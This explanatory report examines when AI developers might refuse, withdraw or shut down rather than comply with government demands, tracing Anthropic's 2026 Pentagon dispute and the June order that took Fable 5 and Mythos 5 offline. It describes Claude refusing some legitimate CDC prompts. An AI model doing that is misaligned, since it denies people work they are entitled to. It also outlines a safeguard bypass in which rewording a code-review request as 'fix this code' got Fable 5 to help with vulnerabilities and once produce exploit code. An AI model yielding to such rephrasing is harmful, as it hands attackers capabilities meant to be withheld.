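# Whether and when AI developers should cease operations rather than comply with demands

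## What does it mean for an AI company to stop rather than comply?

An AI company may face a demand, usually from a government, that it believes would cause serious harm if it complied. It can comply, contest the demand, refuse to serve whoever made it, withdraw a product from the market, or shut down. Email providers and other technology companies faced similar choices years ago. AI developers faced this one in 2026, when the US government made two very different demands of the same firm.

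In February 2026 the US Department of War (the Pentagon) told Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, to accept an "any lawful use" clause, which lets a government customer use a model for anything the law permits. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the Pentagon's demand. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that if the Pentagon dropped Claude, the company would help move the work to another supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over how the armed forces operate, according to Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure*.

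Anthropic kept everything running that day and offered to keep Claude available, on its own terms, for as long as the Pentagon needed it. "Stopping" describes this only loosely, so three narrower terms are more useful: refusal, withdrawal and closure. In a refusal, a company declines a demand but continues its business. In a withdrawal, it ends access to a product for one customer, one country or everyone, but the company survives. In a closure, it ends all its operations, whether or not it is legally dissolved.

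### How a model reaches its users

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, which are set during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A developer's ability to shut it down therefore depends on where the copies are.

Most people use a model over the internet. The weights stay on computers that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can block one account or disable the model for everyone. It cannot always cut off only a particular group of users. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

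Many businesses use a developer's AI through a cloud host instead. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, copies the developer's software into accounts that AWS staff run and the developer cannot enter. The developer presumably needs the host's cooperation to end access there.

A developer has even less control when the customer runs the model on its own secure network. Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April that it cannot see what Claude does once the Pentagon has deployed it and has no "kill switch" for it, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). The claim served Anthropic's interests, because the company was fighting a government finding that it posed a risk to military systems. But if the claim is right, Anthropic also could not have withdrawn Claude from those networks on its own. OpenAI chose a different arrangement for its Pentagon contract. Its *Our agreement with the Department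 of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only service with filters that OpenAI runs and updates, security-cleared OpenAI staff involved in the work, and no copies on "edge devices" (machines in the field, such as drones). By that description, OpenAI could still shut the service off, though a military customer may well dislike that dependence.

Open-weight models are the extreme case. Once their developers publish the weights, anyone can download them, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards with further training.

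Developers also limit what a model will do in different ways. Usage restrictions are uses a developer forbids by contract or policy, and they bind the customer without changing the software. Refusals trained into the model are part of its weights, so every copy has them. Classifiers are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Perez notes that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. The public got Fable 5, with classifiers that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, while a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted. A demand to "remove the safeguards" could therefore mean deleting a contract clause, turning off a classifier or retraining the model. A contract can be changed with a signature, but retraining requires skilled people and computing power, and a customer without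 the weights cannot do it alone.

### Four kinds of demand

In the simplest case, a customer demands that the developer accept certain contract terms, which doesn't require building or delivering anything new. The two sides can bargain over such terms. For example, OpenAI's agreement lets the Pentagon use its system for "all lawful purposes" and adds language on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

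A demand to supply is more burdensome because the developer must deliver a model, or keep it running, for a customer it would rather not serve. A demand to change the model requires work on the product itself. The obvious US legal tool for both is the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that lets the president direct private production for national defence. Officials threatened Anthropic with it in February, but accounts differ on which kind of demand they had in mind. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that officials spoke of using the software even if the company did not agree, which is a demand to supply. Amodei described a threat to force the removal of safeguards, which is a demand to change the product. Claude was already running on the Pentagon's classified networks, so an order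 to keep supplying it would have required little new work, whereas an order to retrain it would have required Anthropic's engineers to work against their employer's policy.

A company cannot defy a demand to withhold access by shutting down, because shutting down satisfies the demand. The June directive, for example, required Anthropic to suspend access to the two models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Defying that order would mean continuing to serve them. Ceasing operations is therefore an alternative to complying only when the demand is to sign, supply or change something.

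*Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a discussion among companies, academics and civil society groups about government demands for user data and for restrictions on what a hosted model will say or do. A demand to restrict content is a demand to change the product, but a demand for user data fits none of the four kinds. A demand for user data led Lavabit, an encrypted email service, to close in 2013. One speaker in the discussion pointed out that what a government can obtain depends on what the company has kept. Safety measures can lead a company to keep more. For example, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards.

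A government can put different kinds of pressure behind the same demand. If it threatens to take its business elsewhere, it is acting as a customer, and the company can lawfully refuse and lose the sale. A supply-chain risk designation, a US government finding that excludes a supplier's products from certain government systems and contracts, does more damage because it can frighten off other buyers. Anthropic warned investors of this risk, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The designation still doesn't require the supplier to do anything, whereas a company that ignores an order with legal force risks breaking the law.

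In practice the line can be hard to see from inside the company. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the June letter, but Perez points out that the directive remains unpublished and its legal basis unstated. That same month OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model, under protest, at the government's request. Perez traces that delay to voluntary agreements between the developers and a government testing institute. If a demand is a request backed by a penalty or by legal force, whether OpenAI faced one depends on what it expected to happen if it refused.

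### From negotiation to closure

The mildest response is to keep negotiating. This takes time and may require the company to give up part of its position, but nothing is final until a deal is signed. Even a signed deal can change. OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement on 28 February and two days later published added language barring intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. A company can also reject specific terms and keep negotiating. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic rejected the latest contract wording but said it was not walking away from the talks.

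A company can comply under protest, doing what the government wants for now while disputing the demand in public. If the demand is to withhold a model, the company mostly loses time and money, which it can recover. But if the company supplies a model for a harmful use, winning the dispute later will not undo what the customer has already done with it.

A company can sue whether it complies or refuses. Suing preserves its claim, but the penalty may stay in force until the courts rule. The appeals court in Washington declined in April to block the Pentagon's measures while it gathered evidence, according to Newsday (2026). A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but in September a divided panel of the appeals court upheld the designation. By late October, Nolan reported, Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still unresolved eight months after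 the company's refusal.

A company that refuses one customer gives up that customer's money and any influence it had as a supplier. The Pentagon cancelled a $200 million contract with Anthropic, Newsday reported, and OpenAI struck a deal of its own. A company can change its mind about a refusal, but it cannot make the customer come back. Declining a new contract also does not remove copies of the model already on the customer's machines.

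Leaving a country, or cutting off a class of customers tied to one, costs more. Amodei said that ending access for firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party cost several hundred million dollars in forgone revenue. No demand forced that decision, so it is evidence only about cost. A company can usually re-enter a market later, though competitors may have established themselves by then. Withdrawing works best when the demand comes from a foreign government. An American developer with American staff and data centres cannot leave the United States without dismantling most of its operations, and the June directive covered users abroad as well as at home.

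Withdrawing a model everywhere disrupts every customer who relies on it, the great majority of whom have nothing to do with the dispute. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic apologised to customers and said the recall affected a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A company can reverse the withdrawal as long as it survives and keeps the weights. Anthropic restored access in stages and had Fable 5 back worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

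A developer might also stop training new models but keep selling the ones it has. It would give up its place among the leaders, and although it could restart training at any time, it may be unable to catch up. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic as not intending to slow down unilaterally, and puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The company would still have to pay bills on that scale during a halt. Halting development would also be an odd response to a demand about an existing model, since the government could still demand that model.

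A company that closes gives up its revenue, its research, its customers' access and its ability to bargain over anything later, all at once. New owners could in principle restart the business, but reassembling its staff would be much harder. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit, a stated public benefit and the interests of those it affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed so that it could sell shares to the public, states that benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. On its face, the directors' duty neither requires closure nor rules it out.

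### Why the model went dark

A user cannot tell from an error message why a developer disabled a model. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with a demand. If it had disabled Claude in February to keep the Pentagon from using it on the Pentagon's terms, it would have been refusing one. A developer may also pause a model without any outside demand because its own tests suggest the model is dangerous.

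What would justify turning a model back on depends on why it was turned off. After a safety pause, the developer needs evidence that the danger has passed, while a company that shut down to refuse a demand is waiting for the government to drop it. In the June case, officials acted because they believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic thought the finding was minor and shut off access because the government had ordered it to. Access returned after the company trained a classifier to block the technique, so a stop that began as obedience ended rather like a safety pause. The case is not an example of an AI company shutting down on principle, but it also doesn't prove that companies will never do so.

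### What closure leaves behind

If a company closes to prevent its model from being used for some purpose, the weights still exist. They are probably its most valuable asset, and a buyer or creditor may end up with them. Copies may also remain with cloud hosts and on customers' networks. Perez warns that stopping an AI system at one point may leave it running elsewhere, and the same is true of stopping a company. The founders could try to delete every copy first, but deletion is irreversible, reaches only the copies the company controls, and could put the directors in conflict with creditors or a court.

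A government might also take control of a company before it can shut down. In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) argues that officials could try to take only the two special shares that together control Anthropic. Those shares carry no claim on the company's profits, so compensation might be far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation at which Anthropic hoped to go public. Porcaro offers this as a hypothesis, calls the legal approach fairly novel and expects lawsuits. If it worked, the government could cancel the closure and keep the model weights.

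A government that took an AI company's model weights could not keep the company's staff as easily. Porcaro expects that engineers could flee. Without them, the government could run the model but would struggle to improve it. The engineers could also join a competitor that had agreed to the demand, taking with them much of what they know about building the next model.

| Case | Kind of demand | Force behind it | Response |
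|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon and Anthropic, February 2026 | Accept contract terms | Threatened loss of business and a designation | Refusal, then lawsuits |
| Pentagon and Anthropic, February 2026 | Supply or change the model | Threatened use of the DPA | Refusal |
| Pentagon and OpenAI, February 2026 | Accept contract terms | No contract without agreement | Negotiation and a deal |
| Commerce Department and Anthropic, June 2026 | Withhold two models from foreign nationals | Order | Compliance under protest, by withdrawal for everyone |
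| US government and OpenAI, June 2026 | Withhold a new model for a time | Request under voluntary agreements | Delay under protest |
| US government and Lavabit, 2013 | Give access to user data | Court order | Closure |

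## What happened when the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude?

US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and for most of that time the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's terms. The fullest account of what changed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out facts that the two sides mostly did not dispute. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In March 2025 it began using Claude Gov, a version of the model for national security work, and in July it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

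The terms were already looser than those for ordinary customers. The Pentagon could use Claude for offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some kinds of intelligence collection, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two prohibitions. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything, so the company relied on the Pentagon to keep to the contract.

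### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two exceptions. From early December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses. Lin found that both men stayed respectful throughout. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. After that, Michael could hardly grant Anthropic the exceptions without departing from his department's rule.

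Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. In a declaration that the government did not dispute, Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, later said that Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He said nothing about Claude being insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the DPA to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Nolan (2026), in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*, reported that Anthropic also turned down a "best and final" offer before the deadline.

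Amodei published the refusal on 26 February and gave a separate reason for each exception. He argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine those records into a full picture of anyone's life. On weapons, he argued that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets alone. He did not permanently rule out such weapons, and said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to help make them more reliable.

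The weapons argument, that the product is not fit for this use, is a familiar one for a supplier to make. The surveillance argument is more unusual, because Amodei conceded that some of the surveillance he wanted to forbid may be legal. Under an "any lawful use" clause, only Congress or the courts could have stopped that surveillance. Amodei wanted the contract to prohibit it in the meantime.

He publicly offered "a smooth transition to another provider" and did not threaten to switch anything off. He had made the same offer privately more than once during the negotiations.

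### Why the Pentagon objected

Pentagon officials thought the law should set the limits on what the armed forces do with a product, and that elected leaders and their appointees should decide among the lawful uses. Michael complained that Anthropic's terms would constrain the department beyond what the law requires. Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Amodei agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions but thought a supplier could still decline to sell for particular uses.

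Officials also doubted that Claude would work when they needed it. Michael argued in a four-page memo of 2 March and in later court declarations that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box" controlled by a hostile company. He cited two conversations. At a meeting on 4 December, he said, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports in the court record link the second conversation to Palantir, a defence software company, and to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

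On Michael's own account, the call was a way to get around a ban, so it would have loosened Anthropic's terms, though a commander would have good reason to dislike needing a supplier's permission by telephone. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to how Claude had been used in the operation abroad, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

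There was better evidence that Claude might refuse a task. In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that it declined some of their prompts. They were using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Still, the episode showed that refusals trained into a model can obstruct legitimate government work, even if the developer doesn't intend it.

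### The order, the boycott and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though the Pentagon and some other agencies had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred the cloud companies that host Claude from dealing with Anthropic, since they also sell to the military, and Anthropic could hardly have kept operating without them.

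Both men also expected Anthropic to keep working for the Pentagon during the phase-out. Hegseth wrote that it would continue to provide its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was not helpful. Six more months of Claude is hard to reconcile with a fear that its maker might sabotage it, even though replacing software inside military systems takes time. Trump's threat also suggests how he would have responded if Anthropic had withdrawn Claude immediately. Anthropic had already offered to help with a transition, so the threat's legal force was never tested.

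Within hours, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI service. The Treasury and the State Department soon followed. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but no deal followed.

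The formal designation was much narrower than Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers on 5 March that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the government's lawyers later took a similar position on one of the two designations, telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for other federal work or commercial work. They said a contractor could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told it not to.

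### Why two courts reached different answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Congress set a different process for challenging each in court. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review an exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic went to a federal district court in San Francisco to challenge the other designation, made under a defence procurement statute known as section 3252, along with the president's order and Hegseth's boycott. The dates below come from Lin's order and the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

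| Date (2026) | District court, Northern California | Appeals court, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues | Anthropic petitions for review |
| 26 March | Lin temporarily blocks the order, the boycott and the section 3252 designation | |
| 8 April | | Judges refuse to pause the 2018-statute designation but speed up the case |
| 19 May | | Oral argument |
| June | | Pentagon reaffirms the designation; Anthropic files a second petition |
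| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims | |
| 25 September | | Judges uphold the designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

The courts were already weighing the dispute differently in the spring. The D.C. Circuit judges refused to pause the designation, setting what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict.

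Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that this means covert acts, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly refusing a contract term. She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. The statute also required the Pentagon to consider less intrusive measures, and Lin found no sign that it had.

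Lin then held that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising them in public. They raised no supply-chain concern until the dispute was in the news, and Michael complained in his memo of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". By then, the government's lawyers no longer argued that Anthropic could interfere with Claude once the Pentagon was running it, and they had conceded that no statute authorised the boycott. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere.

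Anthropic sometimes used strong language too. In a memo to staff dated 27 February, which the news site The Information later published, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal as "safety theater". The government cited the memo in court as a reason to distrust the company, but the district court found no evidence that officials had seen it when they made the designation.

The 2018 statute has a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny or disrupt its function. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic's conduct met this definition. Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks and that those restrictions had stopped government users more than once. The dispute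 over the operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority did not think the definition required a bad motive. In a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, Katsas wrote that it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic had argued that it could not access a model once the Pentagon was running it. Katsas answered that the Pentagon would need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes each one through training. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that he made the same point in May, when he said that AI would be totally different three months later. This is probably the majority's best argument, since a copy of Claude that was never updated would be safe from Anthropic's interference but would soon be outdated.

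But Lin noted in response that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version, and that the Pentagon decides when to install it. Testing should catch a model that refuses ordinary military tasks. It might miss a subtler flaw, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

The two courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic had a fair hearing. Lin held that the government should have let the company respond before acting, because officials had shown no real urgency. The D.C. Circuit majority thought a later hearing was enough. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, considered the company's reply and refused to reverse its decision in June.

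The judges drew opposite conclusions on free speech from much the same events. Katsas noted that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a contract even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. Negotiations continued after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic finally refused the clause, so Katsas concluded that the refusal had prompted the action.

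The timing can't settle this, because Amodei refused the clause and criticised the Pentagon in the same public statement. The judges also applied different burdens of proof. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech, whereas Katsas required Anthropic to prove that the speech was the cause. Lin was also judging far more sweeping measures. The refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped wanting Claude, but it is a much weaker explanation for why Hegseth tried to stop other companies from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

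Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing. In her dissent she pointed out that "manipulate" comes at the end of a statutory list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she read it as also requiring deliberate subversion and deceit. She argued that Congress had not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. The law professor Eugene Volokh noted in Reason that she did not reach the free-speech question because she thought the statute gave the Pentagon no authority to act.

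Henderson's reading makes better sense of the list, though the majority has a point about "any person", since Congress wrote "an adversary" in the other statute. If a supplier "manipulates" a product whenever it limits what the product will do, the statute covers many ordinary software companies, and Congress had little reason to mention malice.

Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, so both rulings can stand for now. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. The government-wide ban and the wider boycott remain blocked. Both rulings could still face years of appeals.

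Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The technology trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) counts three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, and he expects it to rehear this one. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

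### What the refusal cost

The $200 million was a ceiling, and small for a company of Anthropic's size. It is unclear how much of it Anthropic lost. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company, but the government later argued in court that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. Lin said her injunction was the reason it had not.

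Anthropic had more to fear from losing other customers. It told the district court that if the measures took full effect, it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and it put the total loss at "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 alone. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with doubts about the relationship. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract had switched to a competitor's model for non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration.

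These are Anthropic's own figures, from a lawsuit in which it had to show serious harm, although the government did not rebut them. The revenue figures are forecasts of what would happen without the injunction, which Lin granted less than four weeks after Hegseth's announcement. After that, the administration let government employees and contractors go on using Claude, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had kept growing. Lin gave this little weight because the injunction was already protecting the company, but the growth does suggest that Anthropic could afford to refuse once a court had blocked the most extreme penalties.

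The refusal also did not end Anthropic's work with the government. In April the company briefed officials on its new Mythos model and offered government partners access to it for cyber defence. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together. Around the same time, news outlets reported that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos.

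### Between compliance and closure

Anthropic used many of the options between signing the clause and shutting down. It gave up all but two of its restrictions, kept negotiating after Hegseth announced the designation, offered to help with the move to another supplier, and sued. It kept operating throughout and didn't withdraw Claude from the Pentagon or anyone else.

Refusing was also easier here than it might be elsewhere, because the existing terms contained both exceptions. Anthropic could refuse by leaving those terms unchanged, without cutting off any customers or changing any software.

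The refusal did little to restrain the Pentagon directly, because Anthropic had withheld permission for two uses but had not made either impossible. Amodei wrote that, to his knowledge, these two exceptions had never held back the military's adoption of Claude. If so, the Pentagon gave up nothing it was already doing, which makes it harder to see why either side found the other's terms intolerable, except on principle.

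Amodei's decision to argue in public probably angered officials, and Michael's memo cited it as a reason for distrust. But it was also the basis of Anthropic's successful free-speech claim before Lin. A company that refused quietly might anger officials less, but it would probably have a weaker free-speech claim if the government punished it anyway.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling, if it stands, creates a different problem for a developer that wants to keep the option of stopping. Michael's central fear was that Anthropic might make Claude stop working. Under the majority's reading, a supplier can be a security risk if it may manipulate a product to "deny" its function, even if its motives are good. Anthropic could at least reply that it had no way to switch off the Pentagon's copies and had promised an orderly transition. A developer that had publicly promised to disable its models rather than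 let a government misuse them could not give that reply, and the Pentagon might designate it a risk before it had refused anything.

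## What happened when the US government ordered access to two models cut off?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, the less restricted version, went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber-defence programme. By Friday night the government had forced both models offline. It wanted Anthropic to stop selling them, whereas in the Pentagon dispute officials had wanted more from Claude than Anthropic would sell.

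Anthropic notified officials of the launch several times beforehand and they did not object, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Government testers had also helped probe the safeguards. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order requiring agencies to create a voluntary scheme for testing new models up to 30 days before release, but the scheme did not exist yet.

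### The bypass

The warning came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, hosts its models and sells competing ones. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, described the method in a statement quoted in *The Once And Future Fable #3* by Mowshowitz (thezvi). The researchers took open-source code with known vulnerabilities and added new code with deliberately planted ones. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but agreed to "fix this code". The researchers then used several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs.

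A repair can help an attacker, who can compare the old and new code to find the weakness. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

Amazon called administration officials on Thursday evening, and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. Accounts of Amazon's role differ. Nolan (2026) cites a report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable 5. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, later denied that a phone call had prompted the order. He told Congress that the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

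### A request, then an order

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Trump's adviser David Sacks said officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Both accounts could be true, since Amodei could have offered to work on the bypass while declining to take the model down. Fable 5 was still online when the 90 minutes ran out.

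Mowshowitz thinks the government's technical complaint was nonsense but argues that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down while it made its case. A voluntary pause would have let Anthropic decide when to restart, and its foreign employees could have kept working on the model. But a company that withdraws a product after one unexplained phone call gives officials a power that Congress has not given them.

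The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

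### Why every user lost access

The Commerce Department did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg printed it on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. It was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

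The letter did not forbid Americans or lawful permanent residents to use the models. But under export law's "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic needed to know the citizenship or residency status of each user, including its own staff.

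Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Since April it had been working with a contractor, Persona, to collect government-issued ID from some users. But Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out that driver's licences in most states do not show citizenship and that foreigners on visas can get them. Passports show citizenship, but not every American has one.

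Business customers posed a harder problem because many connect Claude to their own software, so Anthropic may know which company sent a request but not which employee. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that the controls could cover foreign staff who reached a model only through such internal tools.

Anthropic's claim is therefore convincing for that Friday night, but less so for the following weeks, when the company could perhaps have reopened Fable 5 to individuals with US passports. Mythos 5 had few customers, so Anthropic could have asked each of them to exclude foreign staff. Either plan could have led to prosecution if someone ineligible gained access, and officials might have seen it as evasion. They wanted the models offline for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Amodei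 told Lutnick that Friday evening that the letter meant taking the models down, Lutnick answered that this was the goal.

Less than five hours after receiving the letter, Anthropic switched off a product used around the world and left its older models running. A developer that runs a model on servers it controls, or on those of cooperative hosts, can probably withdraw it within a few hours.

### Was the order justified?

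Fable 5 was fit for public release only because its safeguards held back the underlying model's hacking abilities. If a user could get past them by rewording a request, officials had reason to worry even if Amazon's researchers had found nothing dangerous. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic had also spent months warning that Mythos was dangerous, and the security researcher Peter Girnus said that "eventually a government takes you at your word" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

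Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. The company said it had set its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the bypass had unblocked only requests within that margin. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, reports that dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code.

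These tests show that the bypass did little in Amazon's examples, but an attacker might have used it on harder targets. As a better test, Mowshowitz suggests taking real software with a flaw that Mythos can exploit and weaker models cannot, and seeing whether someone using the bypass on Fable 5 can exploit it too. Without such a result, Anthropic has the stronger case, because it described its tests and the outside expert who read Amazon's report agreed with Anthropic, while the government's letter contained no evidence.

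Anthropic said officials should be able to stop unsafe deployments through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that Amodei had made a similar proposal in an essay that month, with outside assessment of the risks and protection against political favouritism. The June order met few of these conditions. Lutnick sent it privately to one company without a prior hearing. Kessler later confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed it, and said the law did not require them to.

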